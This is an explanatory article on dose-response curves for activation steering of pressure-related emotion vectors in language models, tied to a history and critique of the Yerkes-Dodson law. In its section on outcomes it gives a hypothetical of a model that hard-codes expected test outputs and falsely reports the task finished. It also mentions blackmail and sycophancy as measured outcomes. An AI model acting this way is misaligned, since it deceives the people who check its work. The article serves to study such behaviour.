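# Dose-response curves for activation steering of pressure-related features

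## What a steering sweep is and what its curve can show

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The model's weights and the prompt stay the same. The researcher picks a vector that represents, for example, a topic, a tone or an emotion concept like desperation, and adds some amount of it to the activations. A steering sweep repeats the same evaluation at a series of amounts, including zero. Plotting the result (say, the percentage of runs in which the model broke a rule) against the amount gives a dose-response curve. The term comes from pharmacology, and much of the reasoning used there also applies to steering.

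### The residual stream and the steering vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers before it predicts the next token. At every token position it keeps a running vector, a few hundred numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. The stream begins as the token's starting vector, and each layer reads from it, computes a result and adds that result to it. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Steering can therefore work from a single point, because a vector that a researcher adds halfway up the stack is available to every layer above.

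To get such a vector, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a model and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They multiplied the difference by a number they called the injection coefficient and added it to the stream while the model worked on some other prompt. One pair of words is a crude contrast, since the difference also contains every accidental way in which the two prompts differ. Averaging over many texts dilutes the accidents. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the averaged version as

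v = μ₊ − μ₋,

where μ₊ is the mean activation on texts with the concept and μ₋ the mean on texts without it. Steering then replaces the residual stream h at the chosen layer:

h ← h + αv.

The number α is the steering strength. A positive α strengthens what v represents and a negative α weakens it.

For emotions, the texts are usually short stories or first-person passages. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had a model write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the residual stream over each emotion's stories and subtracted the mean across emotions. They also removed the directions along which emotionally neutral transcripts vary most, to keep unrelated features of the text out of the vectors. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) built a single vector from passages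 about four pleasant states minus passages about four unpleasant ones.

The direction of a negative dose depends on what researchers subtracted to build the vector. A negative dose of Sofroniew and colleagues' "desperate" vector moves the residual stream away from desperation, towards the average of all the emotions on their list. A negative dose of Berg and Kaiser's vector moves it towards distress, frustration, weariness and dread. So subtracting "calm" need not be the same intervention as adding "desperate", even though both sound like adding pressure.

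### Dose

The number α means little by itself, because its effect depends on how long v is and on how long the residual stream already is at that layer. Adding a vector of length 20 changes a stream of length 40 a great deal and a stream of length 4,000 hardly at all. A more useful unit is the length of what the researcher adds, divided by the typical length R of the stream:

dose = α‖v‖ / R.

If R is 80 and v has length 20, a dose of 0.05 means adding a vector of length 4, so α is 0.2. Sofroniew and colleagues use this unit. One of their sweeps of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran from −0.1 to +0.1. Berg and Kaiser start from the same ratio but rescale it for each model, so that 1 is the strongest dose at which the model still writes coherent text and −1 is a dose of the same size in the opposite direction.

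At dose zero, the model runs without steering. Its residual stream may still contain a good deal of the desperate direction if, for example, the prompt describes a deadline seven minutes away. Dose zero therefore doesn't mean "no desperation", and the starting level can differ considerably between prompts.

### Which features count as pressure-related

A pressure-related feature is an internal representation of a state that people associate with pressure or its absence: desperate, afraid, nervous, frustrated, angry or calm. Psychologists often place such states on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to activated). *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores both from −1 to +1, with 0 as neutral. The layout goes back to the psychologist James Russell's 1980 circumplex model, which arranges emotions around a circle. *The Confrustion Constellation*,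 a review of research on confusion and frustration, labels the four quarters of the circle happy (pleasant, activated), anxious (unpleasant, activated), sad (unpleasant, low arousal) and content or relaxed (pleasant, low arousal).

Desperation, fear, nervousness and anger belong in or near the anxious quarter, diagonally across from calm, so a move from calm to desperate changes both valence and arousal. *There is no happiness in positive affect*, a paper on how researchers misread models of affect, describes a later version of the circumplex, turned by 45 degrees, in which one dimension follows this diagonal from relaxed to distressed. A sweep of "desperate" or "calm" probably resembles that dimension more than a pure change in arousal. This matters when comparing the result with the Yerkes-Dodson law, the textbook claim that performance peaks at a moderate level of arousal.

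"A more desperate model" is shorthand for a model with more of the desperate vector in its residual stream. This vocabulary does not imply that the model feels desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person under the influence of an emotion and that depend on internal representations of the emotion concept. They add that functional emotions do not imply subjective experience. Berg and Kaiser leave the question of experience open, and Sun and colleagues adopt the two scales as a modelling choice. The working claim is that changing the representation changes the behaviour.

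### Five shapes

The rates in this table are fictional. Each row gives the percentage of runs that show some behaviour at five doses.

| Shape | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Levelling off | 14 | 32 | 44 | 50 | 51 |
| Threshold | 10 | 10 | 11 | 46 | 48 |
| Inverted U | 14 | 32 | 44 | 50 | 28 |
| U | 48 | 30 | 22 | 31 | 49 |

Rising, levelling-off and threshold curves are all monotonic, meaning that the outcome never reverses direction as the dose rises. Each has a mirror image that falls. On a threshold curve, almost all the change happens within a narrow band of doses. Here the jump is somewhere between 0 and +0.05, which is as precisely as five doses can locate it. An inverted U rises to a peak inside the tested range and then falls, and a U does the opposite.

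The levelling-off and inverted-U rows are identical at the first four doses. A researcher who stopped at +0.05 could not tell them apart, and one who expected an inverted U might draw one through the levelling-off data. A plateau is compatible with a later fall but isn't evidence of one. The inverted U in the table also depends entirely on its last dose, which is weak evidence if the model's writing starts to become incoherent at that dose.

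Whether a curve is a U or an inverted U depends on what the researcher measures. If the inverted-U row gives the percentage of tasks solved, the percentage failed is 86, 68, 56, 50 and 72, which forms a U. An inverted U means that a middle dose is the worst if the curve measures a harmful behaviour, and the best if it measures task quality.

Whether a curve looks straight depends on how the dose is scaled. Equal steps in α may not be equal steps in how strongly the model represents desperation, so the "rising" row could become a bend under a different, equally reasonable scale. Rescaling the dose cannot create or remove a peak, provided that every increase in dose increases the represented state. Checking this condition requires measuring the state as well as the behaviour.

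Some of these shapes follow from the arithmetic of steering, whatever the vector represents. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyzed the effect of α in a simplified transformer that has learned its training data perfectly. As α increases, the probability of the steered concept rises along an S-shaped curve, while most individual tokens become more likely and then less likely. Cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, changes near zero by roughly cα², where c is never negative. This gives a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at the unsteered model, because the model already fits its training text as well as it can and a small push in either direction cannot improve the fit.

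A task-quality curve that peaks at dose zero and falls on both sides looks like the textbook curve of performance against arousal, but damage to the model would produce the same shape. A peak clearly away from zero would be more interesting. The theorem concerns average prediction over the training text, so a modest dose could still improve a particular task. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that at extreme doses a transformer's output no longer depends on the prompt, so a curve may flatten there for reasons unrelated to emotion.

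### Why the shape matters

Suppose that the "rising" row is the rate at which a model breaks rules as the dose of "desperate" goes up. Then less desperation is better everywhere in the tested range, and a developer who can reduce it has no reason to stop early. Now suppose that the inverted-U row is the percentage of tasks the same model solves. Going from −0.10 to −0.05 costs 10 points of rule-breaking and buys 18 points of solved tasks. The next step costs 10 and buys 12, and the one from 0 to +0.05 costs 10 and buys only 6. Beyond that the model breaks more rules and solves fewer tasks, so nobody would choose to go there. Everything below +0.05 is a trade-off, and where to settle depends on how bad a broken rule is compared with an unsolved task. (A trade-off does not require a peak, since quality that simply rose with desperation would produce one too. What the peak adds is a point past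 which there is nothing left to trade.)

The curve's shape also matters for monitoring. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language companion to the Sofroniew paper, proposes tracking the activation of emotion vectors during training or use as an early warning of misbehaviour. If harm follows a threshold curve, the alarm can be set just below the jump, but if harm rises steadily, setting it requires a judgement about how much harm to accept. Results from a sweep may still not carry over to monitoring, because a sweep measures what happens when a researcher adds the vector from outside, while an alarm would respond to activation that arises from the conversation itself.

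A test at one dose can mislead under any of these shapes. In the inverted-U row, desperation appears to help with the task when 0 is compared with +0.05 (44 to 50) and to hurt when 0 is compared with +0.10 (44 to 28), though both measurements are correct. In the threshold row, a test at −0.05 shows no effect. Testing only the two ends can also mislead, since the U row is 48 at one end and 49 at the other, which would look like no effect.

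If a curve is monotonic, a single dose is a safer guide to the direction of the effect, but not to its size. For example, two models' rule-breaking might both climb from 0 to 60 per cent under steering, with one reaching the halfway point at a dose of 0.02 and the other at 0.06. The first would look many times more affected at 0.02, but the two would look the same at 0.15. Pharmacologists distinguish potency (how much dose an effect takes) from efficacy (how large the effect can get). *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) applies this distinction to comparisons between a model in ordinary chat and the same model working as a tool-using agent. The ratio of the two effects at a single dose cannot show whether the curve has shifted sideways (potency) or changed height (efficacy).

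### Three outcomes

A sweep can track any outcome that a researcher can score. For pressure-related features, the outcomes that matter most are rule-following, honesty and task quality. Rule-following is whether the model keeps to its constraints. Blackmail breaks them, and so does reward hacking, which is passing a test in a way that defeats its purpose. Honesty includes admitting failure and resisting sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Task quality is whether the code works or the answer is right.

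One run can count towards all three. For example, a model might face a coding task whose tests no genuine solution can pass, hard-code the expected outputs, and report that the function is finished. An automatic grader would record a success, a reader of the code would record a broken rule, and a reader of the final message would record a false statement. At a lower dose, the same model might write the same code but admit to hard-coding the outputs, which would change the result for honesty but not for rule-following.

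So there is no reason to expect one curve for all three, and good reason to score them separately. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, similarly had a judge model grade every steered answer three times, once for the trait they were steering, once for coherence and once for relevance to the question. Coherence needs its own score because a high dose can leave a model unable to write an intelligible email, and so unable to blackmail anyone with it. A plot of blackmail alone would show that collapse as an improvement in behaviour.

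## What Yerkes and Dodson measured in 1908, and how it became a law about arousal

The textbook Yerkes-Dodson law about arousal and performance is based on a narrower experiment, reported in *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation* (1908). Robert Yerkes, a psychologist at Harvard, and John Dodson, a master's student there, gave forty mice electric shocks of different strengths and counted how many tests each mouse needed to learn which of two boxes to avoid. They did not measure arousal or performance, and in one of their three sets, mice learned fastest with the strongest shock. Later writers extended the findings into a law about arousal and performance, and a person reading a steering curve could easily overgeneralize in the same way.

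### The experiment

Each mouse started in a small chamber facing two boxes, one with white cardboard and the other with black. If it entered the white box, it could walk through to its nest. If it began to enter the black one, the experimenter pressed a key that sent a current through wires on the floor, and the mouse usually retreated and tried again. The experimenter swapped the cards between sides irregularly, so a mouse could not succeed by always going left.

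Each mouse had ten tests every morning until it went three days in a row without an error. Its score was the number of tests before those three days, so a mouse that made its last mistake on day 15 scored 150. A low score means fast learning, so if a medium shock works best, the scores form a U rather than an inverted U.

Yerkes and Dodson varied the difficulty by changing the light in the boxes. In their first set of experiments, which they called medium, light came in through a 15-centimetre gap behind the cards. For the easy set, they narrowed the gap to 2 centimetres, which made the black box much darker, and cut a hole in the card over the white box to keep it bright. For the difficult set, they kept the narrow gap but used a card without a hole, so both boxes were dim.

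Each mouse worked at one difficulty and received one strength of shock throughout. The shock strengths in the medium set are estimates because the experimenters calibrated their equipment only afterwards.

| Discrimination | Shock (units) | Mice | Average tests before the perfect days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 135 | 4 | 82.5 |
| Easy | 195 | 4 | 65 |
| Easy | 255 | 4 | 50 |
| Easy | 375 | 4 | 55 |
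| Easy | 420 | 4 | 42.5 |
| Medium | 125 ± 10 | 4 | 187+ |
| Medium | 300 ± 25 | 4 | 80 |
| Medium | 500 ± 50 | 4 | 155 |
| Difficult | 135 | 2 | 195 |
| Difficult | 195 | 2 | 120 |
| Difficult | 255 | 2 | 155 |
| Difficult | 375 | 2 | 255 |

The plus sign marks a group whose true average is higher than the number shown. Three of its four mice had still not learned after 200 tests, when the experimenters gave up on them.

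Yerkes and Dodson had expected mice to learn faster with every increase in shock until the shock became injurious. Their first set of experiments, at medium difficulty, contradicted this. They then made the task easier, mainly to save time, and found that the strongest shock was best after all. The most interesting part of the law, that the best shock strength depends on difficulty, began as their guess to explain this conflict. They tested it on eight mice with a more difficult task.

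### What the numbers support

The best evidence that difficulty matters comes from the doses that the easy and difficult sets share. Between 195 and 375 units, the average number of tests needed fell from 65 to 55 on the easy discrimination and rose from 120 to 255 on the difficult one. Two mice per dose is a very small sample, but the gap on the difficult discrimination was wide. Both mice at 375 units needed at least 230 tests, while both at 195 needed 130 or fewer.

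The evidence for the exact shapes of the curves is weaker. The easy curve has a kink because learning was slightly slower at 375 units than at 255. Yerkes and Dodson attributed this to the small number of animals and thought the curve would probably have fallen regularly with ten mice per dose. They didn't express the same doubt about the difficult set, where they had half as many mice per dose, and called its results no less conclusive.

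One mouse also accounts for much of the slow start of the easy curve. Three of the four mice at 135 units needed 40, 70 and 70 tests. The fourth made no errors on days 8 and 9 but erred again on day 10, and needed 150. Without this mouse, the group's average is 60, below the 65 at the next dose up.

Yerkes and Dodson also concluded that the best shock gets weaker as the task gets harder. It was 420 units for the easy discrimination, 300 for the medium and 195 for the difficult. But 420 was the strongest shock they tried on the easy task, because they did not want to injure the animals, so it is unknown whether a stronger one would have slowed learning. On the medium task, 300 was the only dose they tested between 125 and 500, so the best strength could lie anywhere in a wide range. They admitted this, though they doubted that another dose would do much better. The difficult task is the only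 one where they tested doses close to the best one on both sides.

The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen, who has studied the 1908 paper's later reception at length, points out in *En artikkel for alle årstider* (2017, "An article for all seasons") that its three curves use three, five and four strengths of shock. These strengths are not quite comparable, so the experiment did not test every level of difficulty at the same set of shocks. He also cites a 1994 reanalysis by Bäumler, who found that the original data gave doubtful support to the claimed results.

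The shape of the curve for the twelve mice in the medium set also depends on which outcome is measured, and this matters more for steering than the number of mice does. In the first 50 tests, the mice made an average of 23.5 errors each under the weak shock, about 21 under the medium shock and 15.5 under the strong one, so performance improved steadily with shock strength. After the fifth day the medium-shock mice improved quickly, while some of the strong-shock mice kept making occasional mistakes for another two weeks, which delayed their reaching the criterion of three perfect days. The amount of training needed to reach that criterion therefore follows a U. If the outcome is accuracy at the end of training, there is almost no curve, because every mouse outside the weakest group eventually had three perfect days.

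### How shock became arousal

For decades hardly anyone cited the paper. According to Teigen, neither arousal nor stress existed as a concept in 1908. The few early references, including books by P. T. Young from 1936 and 1943, treated the results as support for an optimal level of punishment, drive or motivation. Diamond, Campbell and colleagues (2007), in *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*, quote a mid-century review by Leo Postman that stays close to the original. Postman wrote of punishment rather than shock, but still held that severe punishment works best for simple habits and mild punishment for difficult ones.

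The idea of arousal came from a separate line of research. In *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)* (1955), Donald Hebb drew on new research about a brain-stem system that keeps the rest of the brain awake and responsive. He proposed that anything an animal senses both guides its behaviour (the cue function) and raises its general level of alertness (the arousal function). He then drew a curve in which the cue function works better as arousal rises to an optimum, and worse as arousal rises further.

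Hebb's curve was a sketch of a theory, and he supported its two sides with very different kinds of evidence. For the left side, he cited an experiment that paid students $20 a day to lie still and see, hear and touch almost nothing. After some hours they could no longer follow a train of thought. For the right side, he used reports of people in danger, including two people in the Montreal newspapers who had time to escape but did not move, and a claim that no more than a quarter of soldiers under attack fire their rifles. His argument does not rely on the dancing mice, and his reference list does not include Yerkes and Dodson.

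Diamond and colleagues note that two other psychologists of the 1950s, Schlosberg and Duffy, described the same single curve, also without referring to the 1908 paper. Meanwhile, Hans Eysenck and the rat researcher P. L. Broadhurst, both at the Maudsley Hospital in London, were reviving the Yerkes-Dodson law by name. From the 1960s on, the two lines of work merged, and writers began to attach the names of Yerkes and Dodson to Hebb's curve. Teigen calls the result a hybrid of Eysenck and Hebb. Hebb's curve had a bend near the start to mark the passage from sleep to waking. Later versions exaggerated the bend or left it out, and many now look like the familiar bell curve.

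When Winton checked introductory textbooks in 1987, almost all of them presented the law in ways that went beyond the original findings or contradicted them. Macmillan's *Figure 4.9 The Yerkes-Dodson Law*, from an introductory textbook, is typical of what Winton criticized. The caption calls the law "very straightforward" and describes a single curve of performance against arousal, without mentioning task difficulty.

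Later accounts of the law have continued to change the dose. The Psychologist's *Y is for… Yerkes–Dodson law* (2018) calls it arousal in one sentence and pressure in the next. In an entry on the law from EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, the dose is a person's level of stress, and in another EBSCO entry it is motivation. *A decrease in physiological arousal accompanied by stable behavioral performance reflects task habituation* (2022) attributes a claim about the locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the brain stem, to the law and adds task engagement to the outcomes. University of Amsterdam's *Peak performance* (2024) credits Yerkes and Dodson with a principle about humans and other animals, whose states range from drowsy to over-active.

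Teigen's 1994 article "Yerkes-Dodson: A law for all seasons" is a history of these substitutions. The doses it lists include stimulus strength, punishment, motivation, drive, emotionality, arousal, stress and anxiety, and the outcomes range from learning and performance to coping, problem solving and memory. For the 2017 retrospective, Teigen checked what more than 200 later works had cited the article for. About half of the earliest correctly cited it as a history of the law's many versions, while the other half cited it as evidence that the law was "well established". The proportion of acceptable citations fell as the total rose, even though Teigen accepted any mention of the law's long history or its critics. Nine in ten of the later accounts also left out the fact that there was more than one curve.

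Later accounts also misreport the experiment itself. Bartlett (1961), a thesis on shock and learning, describes the subjects as hungry rats. Simply Psychology's teaching page, *Yerkes-Dodson Law of Arousal and Performance*, says the mice were shocked in the white box. Nebel's *Yerkes-Dodson* (2024), a post written to debunk the law, wrongly puts the number of mice at 12 and finds the U in only one of the three experiments, when both the medium and the difficult sets have one. The original paper is short and freely available, so there is little reason to cite it from a summary.

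### What each substitution changes

Yerkes and Dodson set the strength of the shock but did not measure the mouse's arousal. If arousal rose with every increase in shock, and shock affected learning in no other way, then a peak in learning plotted against shock would also appear when plotted against arousal, and relabeling shock strength as arousal would do little harm. The first condition is plausible, but the second is probably false, because the mouse also learned from the shock that it had chosen the wrong box.

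In Hebb's terms, shock has a cue function as well as an arousal function. A current of 125 units was only just strong enough for the mice to react to. They may have learned slowly because the signal was faint, or, as Yerkes and Dodson thought, because so weak a shock was hardly worth avoiding. Neither explanation requires low arousal, so the low end of the 1908 data may be unrelated to the low end of Hebb's curve, which describes sleepers and bored students.

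Calling the shock "stress" or "pressure" takes the claim even further from the experiment. The shock was brief, came only after a mistake, and could be ended by learning, none of which is true of a heavy workload. Corbett (2015), in *From law to folklore*, traces how management writers turned the experiment into a law of work stress, finds no empirical basis for that law, and objects that managers still use it to justify keeping stress levels up.

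The same difficulty arises when a researcher adds a "desperate" vector to a model's residual stream and labels the axis "arousal", since the vector also shifts valence. Steering also differs from the 1908 procedure because the experimenter adds the vector whether or not the model has just made a mistake, so the vector provides no information about which answers are wrong.

The change from speed of learning to performance is less conspicuous but probably bigger. Yerkes and Dodson measured how long mice took to form a new habit. Performance usually means how well someone does a thing they can already do, such as sitting an exam or taking a penalty. A strong shock might slow the learning of a habit without affecting how well the animal carries it out afterwards. In a steering sweep, the model's weights stay fixed from one dose to the next, so the sweep measures performance in this ordinary sense.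 Even a well-established law about habit formation would be poor grounds for predicting the sweep's results. The mouse experiments are also no guide to outcomes such as blackmail or sycophancy, which are neither learning speed nor task performance.

Yerkes and Dodson found that on an easy discrimination, stronger shocks worked better, up to the strongest they were willing to give. A reader who knows only the single curve, which leaves out task difficulty, would expect the strongest dose to do harm on any task. Diamond and colleagues give an example from memory research. Andreano and Cahill found that people remembered best at a middle level of the stress hormone cortisol, and said the Yerkes-Dodson law would predict this. Diamond and colleagues reply that under the original law, high levels should improve memory on simple tasks and impair it on complex ones, so a single inverted U covers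 at most half of the law. They add that the single curve cannot account for the lasting, vivid memories that people often form in moments of intense emotion.

The single curve is also very hard to refute. If performance rises with stress in some study, a defender can place that study on the left of the peak, and if it falls, on the right. Peter Hancock remarked, crediting Teigen, that the inverted U "never saw a data set it could not explain". Putting difficulty back only partly solves this, because a defender can still call a task easy because its curve rose and difficult because its curve turned downward. Diamond and colleagues concede that difficulty is a subjective measure. Yerkes and Dodson at least set difficulty in advance, with a hole in a piece of card. Someone who steers a model on easy and hard coding problems likewise needs to sort the problems before looking at the curves.

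### The case for reading shock as arousal

None of this shows that the modern law is false, and relabelling shock strength as arousal can be reasonably defended. Scientists often generalise from the particular thing they manipulated. Hebb suggested that there might be "just one general drive state that can be aroused in different ways", by hunger or pain or threat. If so, shock was a convenient way of raising that state, and a law about shock is a special case of a law about arousal. Lecture slides from the Personality Project, a psychology teaching site, make this step explicit. They first call the electric shock a "drive inducer", then describe how psychologists interpreted the result as a relationship between arousal and performance. Yerkes and Dodson had wider ambitions themselves, and ended their paper by promising to repeat the work on other animals.

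Not everybody dropped task difficulty from the law. The same slides keep separate curves for easy, moderate and hard tasks. Anderson (1994), in *Impulsivity, caffeine, and task difficulty*, gave 100 people five doses of caffeine and tested them on an easy task (crossing out letters) and a difficult one (verbal ability). Anderson's version of the law concerns arousal and performance, but the optimal level of arousal still falls as the task gets harder.

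The best evidence for the defence is Broadhurst's 1957 experiment, which Diamond and colleagues describe. Broadhurst trained rats to escape from under water by telling two visual signals apart. The rats learned an easy discrimination fastest at the highest level of motivation, but did best on a harder one at an intermediate level. This is the 1908 pattern in a different species with a different threat, which is some reason to think the cause is more general than electric shock. However, it doesn't justify the change of outcome, because Broadhurst also measured how fast animals learn.

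Sources disagree about whether the earlier follow-ups replicated the findings. Diamond and colleagues write that Yerkes and then Dodson did replicate them. Nebel says that studies of chicks in 1911 and kittens in 1915 did not, because learning never slowed as the shocks got stronger. The lack of a slowdown is weak evidence either way, because Yerkes and Dodson also found none on their own easy task.

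The weak point of the defence is its assumption of a single state. Hebb expected that arousal would turn out to vary in kind as well as in amount, and Hancock and Ganey (2003), in *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*, consider it evident that the single-arousal idea has failed. If shock and submersion do act through one state, plotting learning against a direct measure of that state should put shocked and submerged animals on the same curve for a given task. Steering allows a similar check. If arousal is what matters, an "afraid" vector and an "angry" vector that raise the model's represented arousal by the same amount should change its task quality by the same amount. If they don't, something other than arousal is causing at least part of the change.

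## What later research on arousal and performance supports

After 1908, researchers looked for the inverted U in rats held under water, employees, students on exercise bicycles and people watching a screen for faint patterns, and found it in some of these settings. The evidence is fairly good for quick perceptual judgements, but studies of stress at work mostly show performance falling as stress rises. The other half of the original law, that the best level of arousal drops as the task gets harder, has less support than people often assume.

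### Rats, water and shock

Defenders of the law usually point to Broadhurst's 1957 experiment. *The effects of punishment intensity and stimulus characteristics on discriminative escape conditioning* (Clark, 1971) describes how Broadhurst held each rat under water for a set time, then released it into an underwater maze where it had to choose between a brighter and a dimmer alley. The dose was the time without air, the difficulty was how similar the alleys looked, and the outcome was how well the rats learned the right choice.

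Broadhurst's results fit the 1908 pattern less clearly than Diamond and colleagues suggest. According to Clark, who follows two earlier critics, the dose made a reliable difference at only one of three levels of difficulty. Learning peaked at a middle dose at that level, and the other two curves were statistically flat. Broadhurst had relied on a significant interaction between dose and difficulty, but an interaction only means that the effect of the dose varied with difficulty. One peaked curve and two flat ones are enough to produce it, and the flat curves have no best dose to compare with that of the peaked curve.

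Other supposed replications have similar problems. *Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives on Non-Linear Relationships* (Diamond, 2005) lists Dodson's 1915 study of cats, Broadhurst's study of rats and several experiments on people as replications. Clark cites reanalyses that found the shifts in the best shock level unreliable in both Dodson's data and the 1908 data, and concludes that no animal experiment that varied difficulty had clearly shown such a shift.

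Whether the curve has a peak depends on what the animal has to learn. Bartlett reviewed experiments on simple conditioning, in which a subject learns that a signal comes before something unpleasant, such as a puff of air to the eye. Learning always increased with the strength of the stimulus, at least up to a plateau. Bartlett thought that choosing between two alternatives always gave an inverted U, but Clark also found rising, falling and flat curves in such tasks. In two studies that varied the shock a rat was trying to escape, stronger shocks only made learning worse. Varying the punishment for a wrong choice produced no consistent curve.

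Clark suggests that a shock hinders learning by causing agitation and helps it by signaling an error. The combined effect can peak at a middle dose even if neither effect does so on its own. For example, if three rising doses add 10, 18 and 20 points through better feedback and subtract 0, 3 and 12 through agitation, the net gains are 10, 15 and 8. Broadhurst's rats may have experienced both effects, because a wrong turn meant more time without air. A peak produced this way is real, but it isn't evidence for an optimal level of arousal.

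### Stress at work

Muse, Harris and Feild (2003) reviewed 25 years of studies on stress and job performance to see whether any had fairly tested the inverted U. The results better supported a steady decline in performance as stress rose. However, all but one of the studies neglected employees with too little stress, treated stress as bad by definition, or took place in settings where stress varied over only part of its range.

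This could hide a peak. Suppose performance is best at 5 on a ten-point stress scale, and a researcher surveys an emergency ward where everyone scores between 6 and 9. The survey will show a decline, but it would also show one if performance fell across the whole scale. The complaint therefore weakens the evidence against the inverted U without adding any evidence for it.

RAND's *Stress and Performance* (2005), a review for the US military, describes a literature split between a steady decline in performance as stress rises and an optimum at moderate stress. Le Fevre, Matheny and Kolt (2003) argue in *Eustress, distress, and interpretation in occupational stress* that managers should drop the idea that some stress improves performance. Other management researchers separate challenges, such as a heavy workload or a complex job, from hindrances, such as red tape and unclear roles, and expect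 the two to affect performance differently. If they are right, the curve relating stress to performance in any workplace depends partly on its mix of challenges and hindrances.

### Heart rate and pupil size

Laboratory researchers can set arousal, or measure it from moment to moment. In *Arousal, anxiety, and performance* (2003), 104 college-age volunteers did a simple reaction-time task while pedalling an exercise bicycle at one of eight randomly assigned levels of exertion, from 20 to 90 per cent of heart-rate reserve (the gap between resting and maximum heart rate). Performance was best at 60 and 70 per cent. Adding a curve to a straight-line trend explained a further 13.2 per cent of the variation in reaction time.

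This is a proper dose-response experiment, with doses on both sides of the peak. Its result counts against the expectation that performance on simple tasks keeps improving as arousal rises, as it more or less did for the easy discrimination in 1908. The drop in performance at the highest levels is harder to interpret, because there were only about 13 people at each level and pedalling near one's limit is tiring and distracting as well as arousing.

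Most of the recent evidence comes from measuring pupil size. In steady light, pupils widen and narrow with arousal, so researchers can use a camera to estimate arousal just before each trial. Beerendonk, Mejías and colleagues (2024), in *A disinhibitory circuit mechanism explains a general principle of peak performance*, used this method while people tried to detect or tell apart faint sights and sounds. Nieuwenhuis (2024), in *Arousal and performance*, calls it the most extensive empirical study to date. Each participant did about 3,500 trials across six tasks, which the researchers adjusted until people were right 75 per cent of the time. They needed that many trials because laboratory volunteers rarely become extremely drowsy or agitated, and an inverted-U curve can look like a straight line over a narrow range of arousal.

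Across 20 equal groups of trials sorted by pupil size, sensitivity (how well people told signal from noise) rose and then fell, and reactions were fastest in the middle. The pattern appeared for both kinds of decision and both senses, and largely remained after a correction for time spent on the task. But pupil size varied spontaneously, so anything that varies with it, such as interest in the task, might account for part of the curve. Because accuracy was held at 75 per cent throughout, the study also could not show whether the peak moves with difficulty.

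The same group then used drugs to change arousal. In *Adaptive arousal regulation*, Beerendonk, Mejías and colleagues (2025) tested 28 men on three days, once on a placebo and once on each of two drugs, for a total of about 177,000 trials. Donepezil had no measurable effect on arousal, while atomoxetine raised heart rate, blood pressure and pupil size. Under atomoxetine, the whole curve moved to the right, and the men still did best near the middle of that day's range. If the best level of arousal were fixed, a general increase should have left more trials on the falling side of the curve.

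Performance was best at moderate arousal within each day, but the level of arousal that counted as moderate differed between days. Beerendonk and colleagues point out that a larger curve could exist in addition to this one, since people perform worse when they are nearly asleep. They compared only two states, placebo and atomoxetine, which is too few to draw the larger curve.

The shape of the curve also depends on what researchers measure and when. In the mouse experiments of *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*, the chance of a mouse being in its best-performing state followed an inverted U against pupil diameter but rose steadily with facial movement. Van Mil, Steijger and colleagues, in *Tracing Pupils and Performance*, report that the inverted U emerged only later within each block of trials. Steijger, Noorman and colleagues, in *Arousal Selectively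 Modulates Recurrent but Not Feedforward Processing*, found that accuracy and later, feedback-driven brain activity peaked at medium pupil sizes, but they found no effect of arousal on the initial processing of visual information. One person doing one task can therefore produce both a peaked curve and a flat one.

### Is arousal one thing?

All of this assumes that arousal is a single quantity, which the psychologist Neiss disputed in a 1988 review of research on motor performance. A terrified person and an eager one may have the same heart rate but very different chances of catching a ball. Neiss wanted to study such states separately, as distinct combinations of thoughts, feelings and bodily changes. Neiss also thought the inverted U was close to trivial even if true, because it means little more than that motivated people outperform both the apathetic and the terrified.

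In *Toward a psychological theory of multidimensional activation (arousal)*, Thayer (1978) split arousal into two dimensions, one from sleep to energy and the other from placidity to tension. A steering vector for "desperate" probably adds more tension than energy, while one for "enthusiastic" may do the reverse. If so, it would make little sense to average their dose-response curves just because both vectors are "high arousal".

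*An Examination of the Inverted-U Curve* (Lind, 1976) tested the idea on rats that had to run to the other half of a box to avoid a shock. Their success rose and then fell as white noise got louder, and did the same as the shock got stronger. But stronger combinations of noise and shock did not make the rats steadily worse. They should have if noise and shock both act by raising one level of arousal, because the two together would start the rats nearer the peak or past it. In a separate experiment, loud noise with a shock did raise the rats' skin conductance, a bodily sign of arousal, more than weak noise with the same shock.

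Lind's preferred explanation was competing responses. A strong shock gave the rats a reason to run, but it also made them reluctant to approach anything they associated with shock. As in Clark's account, two opposed effects produce the peak, and neither of them is excessive arousal.

Hancock and Ganey want to replace the inverted U with an "extended U", which has a broad, flat top and steep edges. The idea, which goes back to a 1989 paper by Hancock and Warm, is that people keep their performance roughly level over a wide range of stress by adapting, for example by concentrating harder. Performance falls quickly once they can no longer adapt. *Performance at the Very Edge* (Hancock, 2009) contrasts this kind of threshold with the "graceful degradation" in older models.

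On an inverted U, a small drop in performance is a sign that the dose is getting too high, but on an extended U there may be no such sign, so a series of flat results doesn't show that the next dose is safe. If a steering vector has no effect at any of five increasing doses, the highest could be in the middle of a plateau or one step from its edge.

### Why simple and complex tasks might differ

Anderson, who later ran the caffeine experiment, published a rebuttal to Neiss in 1990. Diamond and colleagues argue instead that critics, including Neiss, have mostly attacked Hebb's single curve and not the original law.

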